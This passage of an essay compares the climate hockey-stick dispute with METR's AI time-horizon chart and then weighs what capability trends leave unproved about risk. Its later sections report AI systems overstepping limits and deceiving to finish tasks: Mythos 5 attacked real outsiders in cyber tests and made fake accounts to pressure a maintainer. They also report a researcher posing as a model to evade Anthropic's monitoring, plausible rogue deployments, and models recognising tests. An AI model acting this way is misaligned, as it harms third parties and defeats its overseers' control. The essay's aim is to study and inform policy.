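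In 2021 the court ruled in favour of both publishers. In February 2024 a jury found that the two writers had defamed Mann. It awarded him one dollar from each in compensation, plus punitive damages of $1 million from Steyn and $1,000 from Simberg, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sanctions Award to Defendants in Mann v. Steyn Defamation Case* (2026) summarises. Both sides planned to appeal, according to Axios' *Climate scientist wins defamation case against conservative writers* (2024).

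Mann's victory soon became expensive. The Climate Litigation Database's *Mann v. National Review, Inc* records that in March 2025 the judge cut Steyn's punitive damages to $5,000. In May he ordered Mann to pay about $477,000 towards the legal costs of Simberg and the think tank. He also penalised Mann because his lawyers had told the jury that his losses were $9.7 million when the correct figure was $112,000. In January 2026 the judge refused to reconsider and ordered Mann to pay the two writers about $28,000 more. Mann (2025), in *Update on NRO Defamation Litigation*, emphasises that the jury's finding still stands.

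The verdict neither settled the scientific argument nor ended the accusations. That same January, Hot Air's *Mann v. Steyn* (2026), an opinion article about whether the case was ready for appeal, still said that the emails had shown Mann "deeply involved in data manipulation schemes".

### What later reconstructions found

Later reconstructions have kept the general shape of Mann's graph. By 2007 the IPCC could cite 14 reconstructions, ten of which covered at least a thousand years. Several vary more than Mann's before the twentieth century, with a warmer Middle Ages and colder centuries after it. Wahl and Ammann also concluded that the original method had probably understated past temperature changes. But none of the reconstructions in the 2006 review showed medieval temperatures as high as those of the late twentieth century.

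These reconstructions are not fully independent, because many share tree-ring records and some share authors. The 2006 panel therefore gave weight to different kinds of evidence. Temperatures measured in deep boreholes and the lengths of mountain glaciers also show the recent warming, although those records could not be used to check the reconstructions before about 1500.

The largest effort since then is PAGES 2k, an international project to reconstruct the climate of the past 2,000 years. In 2013 its 78 researchers published separate reconstructions for seven continental regions and found that long-term cooling had ended in the late nineteenth century. In 2019 the project applied seven statistical methods to its global database, and all seven showed the fastest warming in the second half of the twentieth century. This answers McIntyre and McKitrick much better than defending the 1998 method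 would, because it shows that the result does not depend on one team's way of combining the data.

The IPCC left long temperature reconstructions out of its main summaries for policymakers in 2007 and 2013. In 2021 it put one back in the first figure, based on PAGES 2k and covering two thousand years. A second panel, which the 2001 figure had lacked, compared observed warming since 1850 with simulations that included or excluded human influence. The 2021 figure therefore showed officials evidence about the cause of the warming alongside the hockey-stick shape.

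### Whether fame attracted the attacks

Critics paid much less attention to similar graphs that were less famous. Other teams had published reconstructions by 2001, and Wahl and Ammann note that Mann's closely resembled one that Bradley and Jones had published in 1993. McIntyre has said that he became interested in the hockey stick when the Canadian government was using it to promote the Kyoto climate treaty. The economist John Quiggin (2006), in *Adventures in social network analysis*, was puzzled that such a "peripheral issue" had attracted so much attention, but the graph's fame is a plausible explanation, because anyone who discredited it could seem to discredit the IPCC.

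But criticism began before the 2001 summary. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *UN's Global Warming Report*, an attack on that summary, cites a critique of the hockey stick from November 2000. The IPCC made the graph a bigger target, but the graph's depiction of the Middle Ages was already controversial.

The Keeling curve is at least as famous as the hockey stick but has been attacked much less, so fame alone cannot explain the attacks. The curve shows the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air at Mauna Loa in Hawaii, which Charles David Keeling began measuring in 1958. The concentration has since risen from about 315 parts per million to more than 420.

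| | Keeling curve | Hockey stick in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| What the line shows | Carbon dioxide, measured directly in air | Temperature, estimated mostly from proxies |
| Main choices in the analysis | Which readings to discard because of local contamination | Which proxies to use, and how to summarise, calibrate and check them |
| Other evidence when it became famous | Measurements at the South Pole, and later at many other stations | A few reconstructions, some using the same trees |
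| What someone who accepts it must concede | Carbon dioxide is rising | Recent warming is unusual |

Some critics of the Keeling curve object that Mauna Loa, where the measurements are made, is a volcano that gives off carbon dioxide. But scientists can identify and discard readings contaminated by volcanic gas, and measurements at the South Pole, thousands of kilometres away, show the same rise. That answer is easy to understand. Following the answer to the objection about centring in the hockey-stick graph requires an understanding of principal component analysis, so most people had to decide which experts to trust.

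Directness probably doesn't explain everything either. The thermometer record is much more direct than tree rings, yet critics have accused scientists of adjusting it to exaggerate warming. The physicist Richard Muller, who had criticised the hockey stick, was suspicious enough to rebuild the record with a new team, which found essentially the same warming in 2011. The last row of the table may therefore matter as much as the others. A person can accept the Keeling curve and still argue that the extra carbon dioxide is harmless, so opponents of climate policy have less reason to dispute the curve.

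The hockey stick had several weaknesses that its makers could have reduced. An unpublished step in the code let critics present a technical choice as a secret. One group of trees strongly influenced the result, so critics could concentrate their attack on it, and the IPCC's summary displayed only one team's reconstruction. Undocumented code later exposed Imperial College's COVID-19 model to similar attacks. Publishing data and code early and showing several teams' results together would have shortened the argument about whether the graph was broadly right, though it would not have prevented hostile attention.

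### Whether the attacks changed opinion or policy

The clearest effect on an official document came in 2003, when White House staff editing an EPA report replaced a reference to the 1999 hockey-stick study with one to a new paper by Willie Soon and Sallie Baliunas. The paper, partly funded by the American Petroleum Institute, disputed that recent warmth was unusual. EPA officials dropped the section on climate change rather than publish the edited version. President Bush had rejected the Kyoto treaty two years earlier, so the criticism seems to have helped his administration defend a position it already held.

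The 2006 hearings may have had little effect even on the members of Congress who attended. RealClimate, which is not a neutral source, reported that most of them seemed to accept the importance of confronting climate change.

The stolen emails probably did more damage. Between late 2008 and January 2010, the share of Americans who thought global warming was happening fell from 71% to 57%. Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues used surveys from this period and concluded that the emails had significantly reduced belief in global warming and trust in scientists, and that the loss of trust was mostly among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic views. A recession and unusual weather could also explain part of the fall. The emails covered much more than the hockey stick, so the graph accounts for only some of the damage.

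At Copenhagen, Saudi Arabia's chief negotiator cited the emails as a reason to doubt that humans were changing the climate. Governments failed to agree on a binding treaty there, but their main dispute was over which countries should cut emissions and who should pay. Saudi Arabia had opposed strong climate agreements long before the emails were published.

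## The METR time-horizon chart: how it is made, used and criticised

METR's time-horizon chart is the closest thing in the AI debate to the hockey stick graph of past temperatures. Both show estimates rather than direct measurements. METR's researchers estimate time horizons from test results with a statistical model, so critics can dispute the tests, the people METR timed and the model.

### From tasks to a trend line

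Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) describe the original method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and getting a program for testing trading strategies to run about 30 times faster takes eight hours. Software scores every attempt.

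METR then hired professionals with about five years' experience and timed them on most of the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, lasting 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. If one person took one hour and another took four, the task counts as two hours long. For 21 tasks, METR's researchers estimated the length themselves.

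Each AI model attempted each task about eight times. Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so the researchers fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% towards zero as tasks get longer:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes a person, and *β* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. Suppose a model has an *h* of 60 minutes and a *β* of 1. The formula gives it a 50% chance on a one-hour task, 80% on a 15-minute task and 20% on a four-hour task.

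Finally, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. The line gave a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that the release dates enter only at this last step. That matters because the unusual centring in the hockey-stick analysis could produce a hockey stick from random data, whereas METR's calculation has no comparable step that favours a rising line. If newer models were no better than older ones, the line would be flat.

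The vertical axis measures how long tasks take a person, which many readers misunderstand. A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person 12 hours. The model usually finishes them much sooner, and the figure does not mean that it can work alone for 12 hours.

### The 2026 revision and the 16-hour limit

In January 2026, METR (2026) released a revised version called Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and corrected others that were confusing or easy to cheat on, for a total of 228. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then re-estimated 14 models, including these:

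| Model | Horizon on the original tasks | Horizon on the revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

Estimated horizons fell for the older models and rose for the newer ones, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. The models themselves had not changed, and METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones and so measure a slightly different trend.

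Even after the revision, the chart's main problem was that too few tasks were hard enough for models to fail. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that, and the revised set has none longer than 30 hours. A month after releasing the set, METR (2026) described it as nearly saturated. In April, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) warned that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete.

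On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart. It also posted a notice on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Nguyen and Fithian wrote in October that the chart ends with Mythos Preview, so an official who looks at it in December 2026 sees nothing about models released since the spring.

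### How governments and investors have used it

The chart's clearest route into government is the *International AI Safety Report*, which Fox says uses it as a key reference. Nguyen and Fithian write that the chart helped prompt calls for a slowdown in AI development, including from Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. They make this claim in the introduction to a statistics paper and do not examine what persuaded either man. Bengio had been warning about AI for two years before the chart existed, so it can only have reinforced a view he already held.

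METR reaches officials more directly through its own work with them than through its chart. It belongs to a consortium run by a US standards agency, works with the UK's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* lists METR's Ajeya Cotra among the planned speakers for September 2026. Two weeks later METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony. According to METR's *Updates*, his subject was the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents, not the trend in time horizons. The chart may have helped METR gain this standing, but such incidents were the immediate reason senators wanted its advice.

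The chart's reputation in the technology industry is easier to document. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) describes days when the whole technology world seems to be waiting for the chart's next update. Economists also use it to make commercial projections. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on how AI coding agents affect the software business, extends METR's trend to estimate when models' time horizons would reach a human working day, week, month and year. It cautions that these dates are extrapolations, not forecasts of when products will be replaced.

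This lends some support to the argument that the chart has served investors more than safety. An investor can act on a rising line immediately, because more capable products should earn more money. A government also needs reason to believe that the products are dangerous, and then has to agree on a law. Nguyen and Fithian write that the chart has "presumably" convinced many people of AI's future returns, but nobody has measured how much investment it caused, and investors were already putting large sums into AI before METR published it in March 2025. It is fair to conclude that the chart helps anyone arguing that AI is advancing quickly, and that companies raising money have wanted to argue this at least as much as safety campaigners have.

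### The criticisms and METR's replies

In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR tests models on contrived, unrealistic software tasks, though he credits METR with being open about this. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a definite test of success, which much real work lacks. Kwa and colleagues had looked into this by scoring the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the model is working. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved about as quickly on messy tasks as on tidy ones. On that evidence, the chart exaggerates what models can do in ordinary work but not how fast they are improving.

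Later findings suggest that the exaggeration is large. METR's *Notes* report that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that pass the automatic tests in a well-known benchmark. In one of those notes, Thomas Kwa, first author of the original paper, writes that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when a model must operate a computer by looking at the screen. Anyone who tells a minister that AI can do 12-hour tasks should specify that these are software tasks.

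A stronger version of the objection is that the chart may also exaggerate the speed of progress. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that all of METR's tasks can be scored automatically, and that reinforcement learning, a common training method, works best on such tasks. If training improves models faster on these tasks than on other work, the gap between their performance on the test and on real work will widen, making the chart's slope too steep. The messiness comparison is some evidence against this, but only for models released up to early 2025.

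Witkin also criticises METR for relying on an "exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers" to time the tasks. Most of the people METR timed had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and Nguyen and Fithian count only about four attempts per task. The best reply is that if everyone METR timed had been half as fast, every task would count as twice as long and every horizon would double, but the doubling time would stay the same.

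That reply works only if the errors are similar for short and long tasks. Of the 31 tasks in the revised set that take eight hours or more, METR had human times for only five and estimated the rest. Kwa acknowledges a colleague's point that if METR has consistently misjudged the long tasks, it may also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. Task times also depend on how well people know the work. When METR tried its method on problems in its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained that code. A "two-hour task" is therefore best understood as one that takes a capable newcomer two hours.

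A more practical complaint about the 50% threshold is that an assistant who fails half the time is not much use. Kwa agrees that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Kwa and colleagues also calculated horizons at 80%, which were four to six times shorter but doubled every 204 days, almost the same rate as the 50% horizons. This similarity is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks at each length, more than METR has in total.

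METR's error bars are too wide for small differences between models to mean much. Its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa writes that he has no idea whether the true figure is three and a half hours or six and a half. But much of this uncertainty comes from which tasks METR chose, and an easy set of tasks raises every model's estimate. The slope of the trend is therefore more certain than any single point.

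*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four different curves to the revised data. They match the past about equally well but disagree strongly about what comes next. METR replies to this kind of objection that an exponential fits the models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. That is a good reply for that period, but the dispute is about the years since.

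Nguyen and Fithian make the most careful criticism. They reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models and estimated how hard each task was for AI, instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on the chart. Their method was also better than METR's at predicting results it had not been fitted to. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

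### How a few tasks can remove an acceleration

Technical choices affect the estimates more as models approach the limit of what the tasks can measure. In a March 2026 research note, Alexander Barry of METR (2026) tested many reasonable alternative choices on Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon. Fitting different curves changed its 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5, and one of the simplest choices changed it more.

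About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so a company could train a model on them, deliberately or not. Excluding those tasks changed most models' horizons by 5–10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning research tasks. On four of these, Opus 4.6 succeeded 50 to 100 percentage points more often than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry thinks the scores are probably genuine.

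A rough calculation shows what this does to the trend. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023, and o3 had one of 121 minutes in April 2025. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026. If the two earlier estimates stay as they are, the average doubling times are:

| Period | All tasks | Private tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 (about 35 months) | 141 days | 157 days |
| o3 to Opus 4.6 (about 10 months) | 115 days | 161 days |

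Progress after o3 looks clearly faster than the average since 2023 when all tasks are included, but the speed-up disappears when only the private tasks are counted. Either choice is defensible, so an analyst who wanted a particular answer could justify the choice that produces it. Time horizons grow quickly with either set of tasks, more than quadrupling in a year even at the slowest rate in the table.

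### How a policy case resting on the chart would fare

METR has avoided some of the mistakes that made the hockey stick easy to attack. It publishes its data and code, so Nguyen and Fithian could redo the analysis without asking permission. It also looks for its own errors, and on 3 March 2026 it corrected a curve-fitting fault that had made the curves too shallow and so inflated recent models' horizons. The correction lowered those horizons by up to 20%.

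The timing of the correction shows the risk of relying on the latest point. METR added Opus 4.6 to the chart on 20 February, and Coast FM reported five days later that the latest results had turned the mood from "feverish to panicked". A campaigner who quoted the new figure to a minister that week would have had to lower it the week after. The correction reflected well on METR, but an opponent could still have called it an admission that the chart was wrong.

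Opponents could criticise the chart using facts that are already known. METR itself warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, the chart ends in May 2026, and whether progress appears to be speeding up depends on a handful of tasks. Answering these points takes several minutes of statistical explanation, and a witness at a hearing may not get that long.

The damage from this would depend on what the campaigner had claimed. The claim that AI models can complete far longer software tasks than they could in 2019 would easily hold, since the increase would still be enormous even if every estimate were off by a factor of ten. A doubling time of roughly seven months is also defensible as a description of 2019 to 2025. A claim that horizons now double every three or four months is much easier to attack, and a predicted date for the first model with a one-month horizon is easier still.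 A law that took effect when a model reached a 40-hour horizon would fail because METR cannot currently measure a horizon that long.

### Other measures, and rules based on thresholds

An official who has seen only one chart may lose confidence in the whole case if somebody discredits that chart. Presenting several measures that show the same trend offers some protection against this. The main alternative to METR's chart is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks into one score. The index doesn't depend on METR's tasks or on timing people, but most readers won't understand its units, whereas anybody can picture a task that takes a day. It would make sense to use METR's chart to explain the trend and Epoch's index to show that the trend doesn't come from one set of tasks.

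*WeirdML Time Horizons*, a smaller project, adds to the evidence by estimating horizons from a different benchmark. It finds that a single curve fits models from June 2023 to February 2026 well. But it relies on AI models to estimate how long the tasks would take people, and acknowledges that it has no true values to check these estimates against.

Agreement between measures is weaker evidence when they share a flaw, as when several temperature reconstructions used the same tree rings. Many AI benchmarks are scored automatically, so they could all overstate progress in ordinary work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) combined six benchmarks with open-ended challenges and information from companies about how they use AI internally. It found that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, but were much weaker at strategic judgement.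 These findings are more useful to an official than a single time horizon, but harder to present on a slide.

Governments can also run their own tests. A British minister, for example, can ask the government's AI Security Institute to check METR's results. METR now runs its tests on the institute's software, so the two organisations are not completely separate. When METR compared its old software with the institute's on the same tasks, the time horizons of five models shifted by between 5% and about 35%, well within the error bars. Publishing such comparisons beside a chart leaves fewer undisclosed problems for critics to reveal.

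Another approach is to write rules that set out what a developer must do if tests show that a model has reached a given capability threshold. Legislators don't have to accept a forecast to adopt such rules, and people who expect slow progress can support them because they think the rules will rarely apply. Many leading developers already have voluntary policies of this kind. But somebody has to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, and the developer may have the best evidence.

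### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 shows how difficult that can be. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, and interviewed about 15 employees, to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's own AI research. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

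The main public evidence is a trend in Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When models from all developers were included, the figure was 1.4. From these numbers alone, a reader could conclude that progress had barely sped up or that its speed had nearly tripled.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. This is a reasonable concern, especially for anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too quickly, but it is also convenient for a company with trade secrets to protect.

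Outsiders cannot inspect the redacted evidence, so it would not persuade them without METR's reputation behind it. Officials have to decide whether they trust the people who saw the data. In that respect the assessment is closer to an expert warning than to a trend chart, even though METR's staff based it on measurements.

There are good reasons to trust METR. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR has also criticised Anthropic publicly, finding in May 2026 that one of the company's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected the result, a substantial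 acceleration.

Some doubt remains even for readers who trust METR. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure about it. METR also depends on companies for access, and a company that disliked its findings could refuse next time. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the assessment appeared. It is hard to say how that would influence the company, because faster progress might attract investors while talk of losing control might worry them.

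The assessment was relevant to a threshold that Anthropic had set. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its own policy. The company made this judgement itself, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

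Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and adds that members should want to see the full report. If members read it in private, they could have their own experts check METR's conclusions without revealing the details to Anthropic's competitors. Most of the public would still have to trust someone else's assessment, but they would no longer be relying on METR alone.

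## What a rising capability curve leaves unproved

A time-horizon chart can be accurate and still not show that AI is dangerous. An official who accepts that AI models are becoming more capable needs four more premises to conclude that they will probably cause serious harm:

1. Models can do in real conditions what they do in tests.
2. Somebody misuses a model, or a model acts harmfully on its own.
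3. Safeguards fail.
4. The harm is large and hard to reverse.

The chart contains little evidence for any of them, which is why METR could rate the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models as low and still think those models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold.

### How risk can fall while capability rises

An illustrative example, with invented numbers, shows how much the missing premises matter. Suppose criminals use an AI model to make 100 attempts a year to break into hospital networks. An attempt succeeds only if the model is capable of the break-in and the safeguards fail to stop it:

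*successful attacks = attempts × capability × chance that safeguards fail*

Capability here means the probability that the model would get in if no safeguard stopped it.

| Scenario | Attempts | Capability | Chance safeguards fail | Successful attacks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 20 | |
| Safeguards improve a lot | 100 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | −60% |
| Safeguards improve a little | 100 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 32 | +60% |
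| Safeguards improve a lot, but attempts triple | 300 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 24 | +20% |

Capability doubles in each of the three scenarios after the first, so their capability charts would look the same. If attempts stay constant, risk falls only when the chance that safeguards fail drops by more than half, in this case to below 0.25.

The formula oversimplifies by treating the three quantities as independent. A more capable model may attract more criminals and be better at getting around safeguards, but it may also help hospitals find and fix their weaknesses before criminals exploit them. Rising capability gives reason to expect the other quantities to change, but it does not show whether the total will go up or down.

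### From a test to a real network

METR's chart mostly measures general software skills. Inferring danger from a test score requires fewer assumptions when the test measures a harmful skill directly, as some tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) do. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that models' time horizon on cybersecurity tasks, at 80% reliability, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, AISI had put the doubling time at 8 months.

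AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for models to attack. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder range, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

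These results are strong evidence of a dangerous capability, but a real attack would be harder in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI noted that models on its earlier ranges also faced no penalty for actions that would trigger security alerts.

The lack of defenders may matter a great deal, because models seem to be worse at hiding than at breaking in. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 52% on evasion, compared with 51% for the older model, and did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

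Benchmark scores can also overstate a skill once models have mastered the benchmark. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on a hacking benchmark but 39% on a version that OpenAI had rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months.

Tests can also understate what a model can do. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. Officials therefore cannot correct for unrealistic tests by assuming that models always perform worse in real use.

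While these doubts remained, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the December results by telling organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. That was a sensible use of a capability test, since better network protection helps against criminals with or without an AI model.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Capability is what an AI system can do, while propensity is what it tends to do when free to choose. AISI told the models to break into its simulated network, so their success shows little about whether they would attack anyone unasked.

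When people misuse a model, their intentions matter more than the model's propensity. Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses by AI companies indicating that criminals and state-associated groups use AI in cyber operations. They also describe AI-assisted scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented, but say that systematic data on how common and severe they are remains limited. An official can therefore be fairly confident that misuse happens, but has no chart of attempts as good as the chart of capability to compare it with.

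Some of the best evidence about models acting harmfully on their own comes from an accident at AISI in July 2026. Staff gave several models a challenge that involved retrieving protected data from a simulated network, and left internet access on, as was then normal. According to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs.

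In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) found that this caused no real-world harm.

One innocent explanation is that Mythos 5 believed everyone involved was part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by re-creating the challenge. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said an attack would harm real people if the researchers asked it directly. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

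The incident is evidence of overreach rather than a desire to cause harm. AISI had set a hacking task and switched off the cyber safeguards, and Mythos 5 went too far in trying to complete it. An ordinary task, such as helping with a spreadsheet, gives a model much less reason to attack anyone. But the incident shows that a model can target outsiders without a malicious user telling it to.

More capable models are not consistently better or worse behaved. In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but they also remarked more often that they were in a test, which makes their lower attack rate harder to interpret.

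In its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR looked for such behaviour outside simulations and assessed capability, alignment and monitoring separately. Its staff had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR found that AI agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits to finish hard tasks, or appear to finish them. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

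METR gave little weight to propensity benchmarks and relied more on actual incidents, which are difficult to turn into a trend chart. Uneven reporting by developers also makes safety trends hard to chart. *The perilous state of frontier AI*, a forum post, cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found that leading companies report capability benchmarks much more consistently than safety ones. Capability charts are common partly because this data is available.

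### Whether safeguards hold

Safeguards can improve as quickly as they do in the invented example. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports tests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests in these tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, nearly a fivefold reduction.

However, that figure comes from OpenAI's own set of jailbreaks, and attackers can invent others. They can also switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify to remove its safeguards. In AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models on cyber skills. AISI has since found smaller gaps, but it does not assume that open-weight models will match the latest jumps in capability.

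Suppose that, in the scenario with much better safeguards and 100 attempts, criminals make half of the attempts with an older open-weight model that has a capability of 0.4 and no working safeguards. Four attacks now succeed with the newest model and 20 with the older one. The total of 24 is higher than the original 20, even though the newest model has become much safer to release.

Companies also need safeguards against their own AI agents. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic posing as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. But monitors that could read the researcher's notes would have discovered the plan almost immediately. The most advanced models had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, so METR concluded that it would be very hard for them to get past the monitoring as the researcher did.

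From all of this evidence, METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also judged that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. Nobody could have worked this out from a time-horizon chart. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so an official should not treat the finding as a description of models released since.

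### How bad the harm would be

The size of the harm is the hardest premise to test, because nobody can ethically stage a catastrophe and the incidents on record have been small. The forum post on frontier AI describes a security exercise in which Claude published a malicious software package. Fifteen real systems ran it before automated scanners detected it. One belonged to a security company with no part in the exercise, and Claude used login details taken from that system to get into others. Existing defences stopped the package, but whether they would stop something larger depends on things AI tests do not cover, such as whether hospitals keep usable backups.

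Bommasani and colleagues advise officials to focus on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. A chatbot that repeats a published hacking guide adds little risk, but a model that carries out the whole break-in for $168 probably adds much more, because the attacker no longer needs the skill to follow the guide.

Irreversible harm also changes what counts as a good safeguard. For ordinary break-ins, cutting successful attacks from 20 a year to 8 is a large improvement. If a single success would be a catastrophe, what matters is the chance of at least one. In the example, better safeguards cut each attempt's chance of success from 20% to 8%. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success falls only from 89% to 57%.

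### Two arguments from the same curve

There is a good case that a general capability curve does not show how dangerous AI is. The software skills that help a criminal attack a hospital also help the hospital defend itself, and investors use the same trend to forecast profits. A government that sees steep progress can reasonably conclude that it should build AI faster than its rivals. Even evidence of harmful behaviour does not settle whether to speed up or slow down. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that senators who had heard the same witnesses describe the Hugging Face attack disagreed over whether slowing AI would give China the lead.

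People who want governments to prepare can accept this and still argue that fast growth is enough reason to start. The *International AI Safety Report*'s "evidence dilemma" is most relevant here. The 2025 edition, which Bommasani and colleagues quote, warns that if capabilities leap suddenly, waiting for stronger evidence could even "make mitigation impossible."

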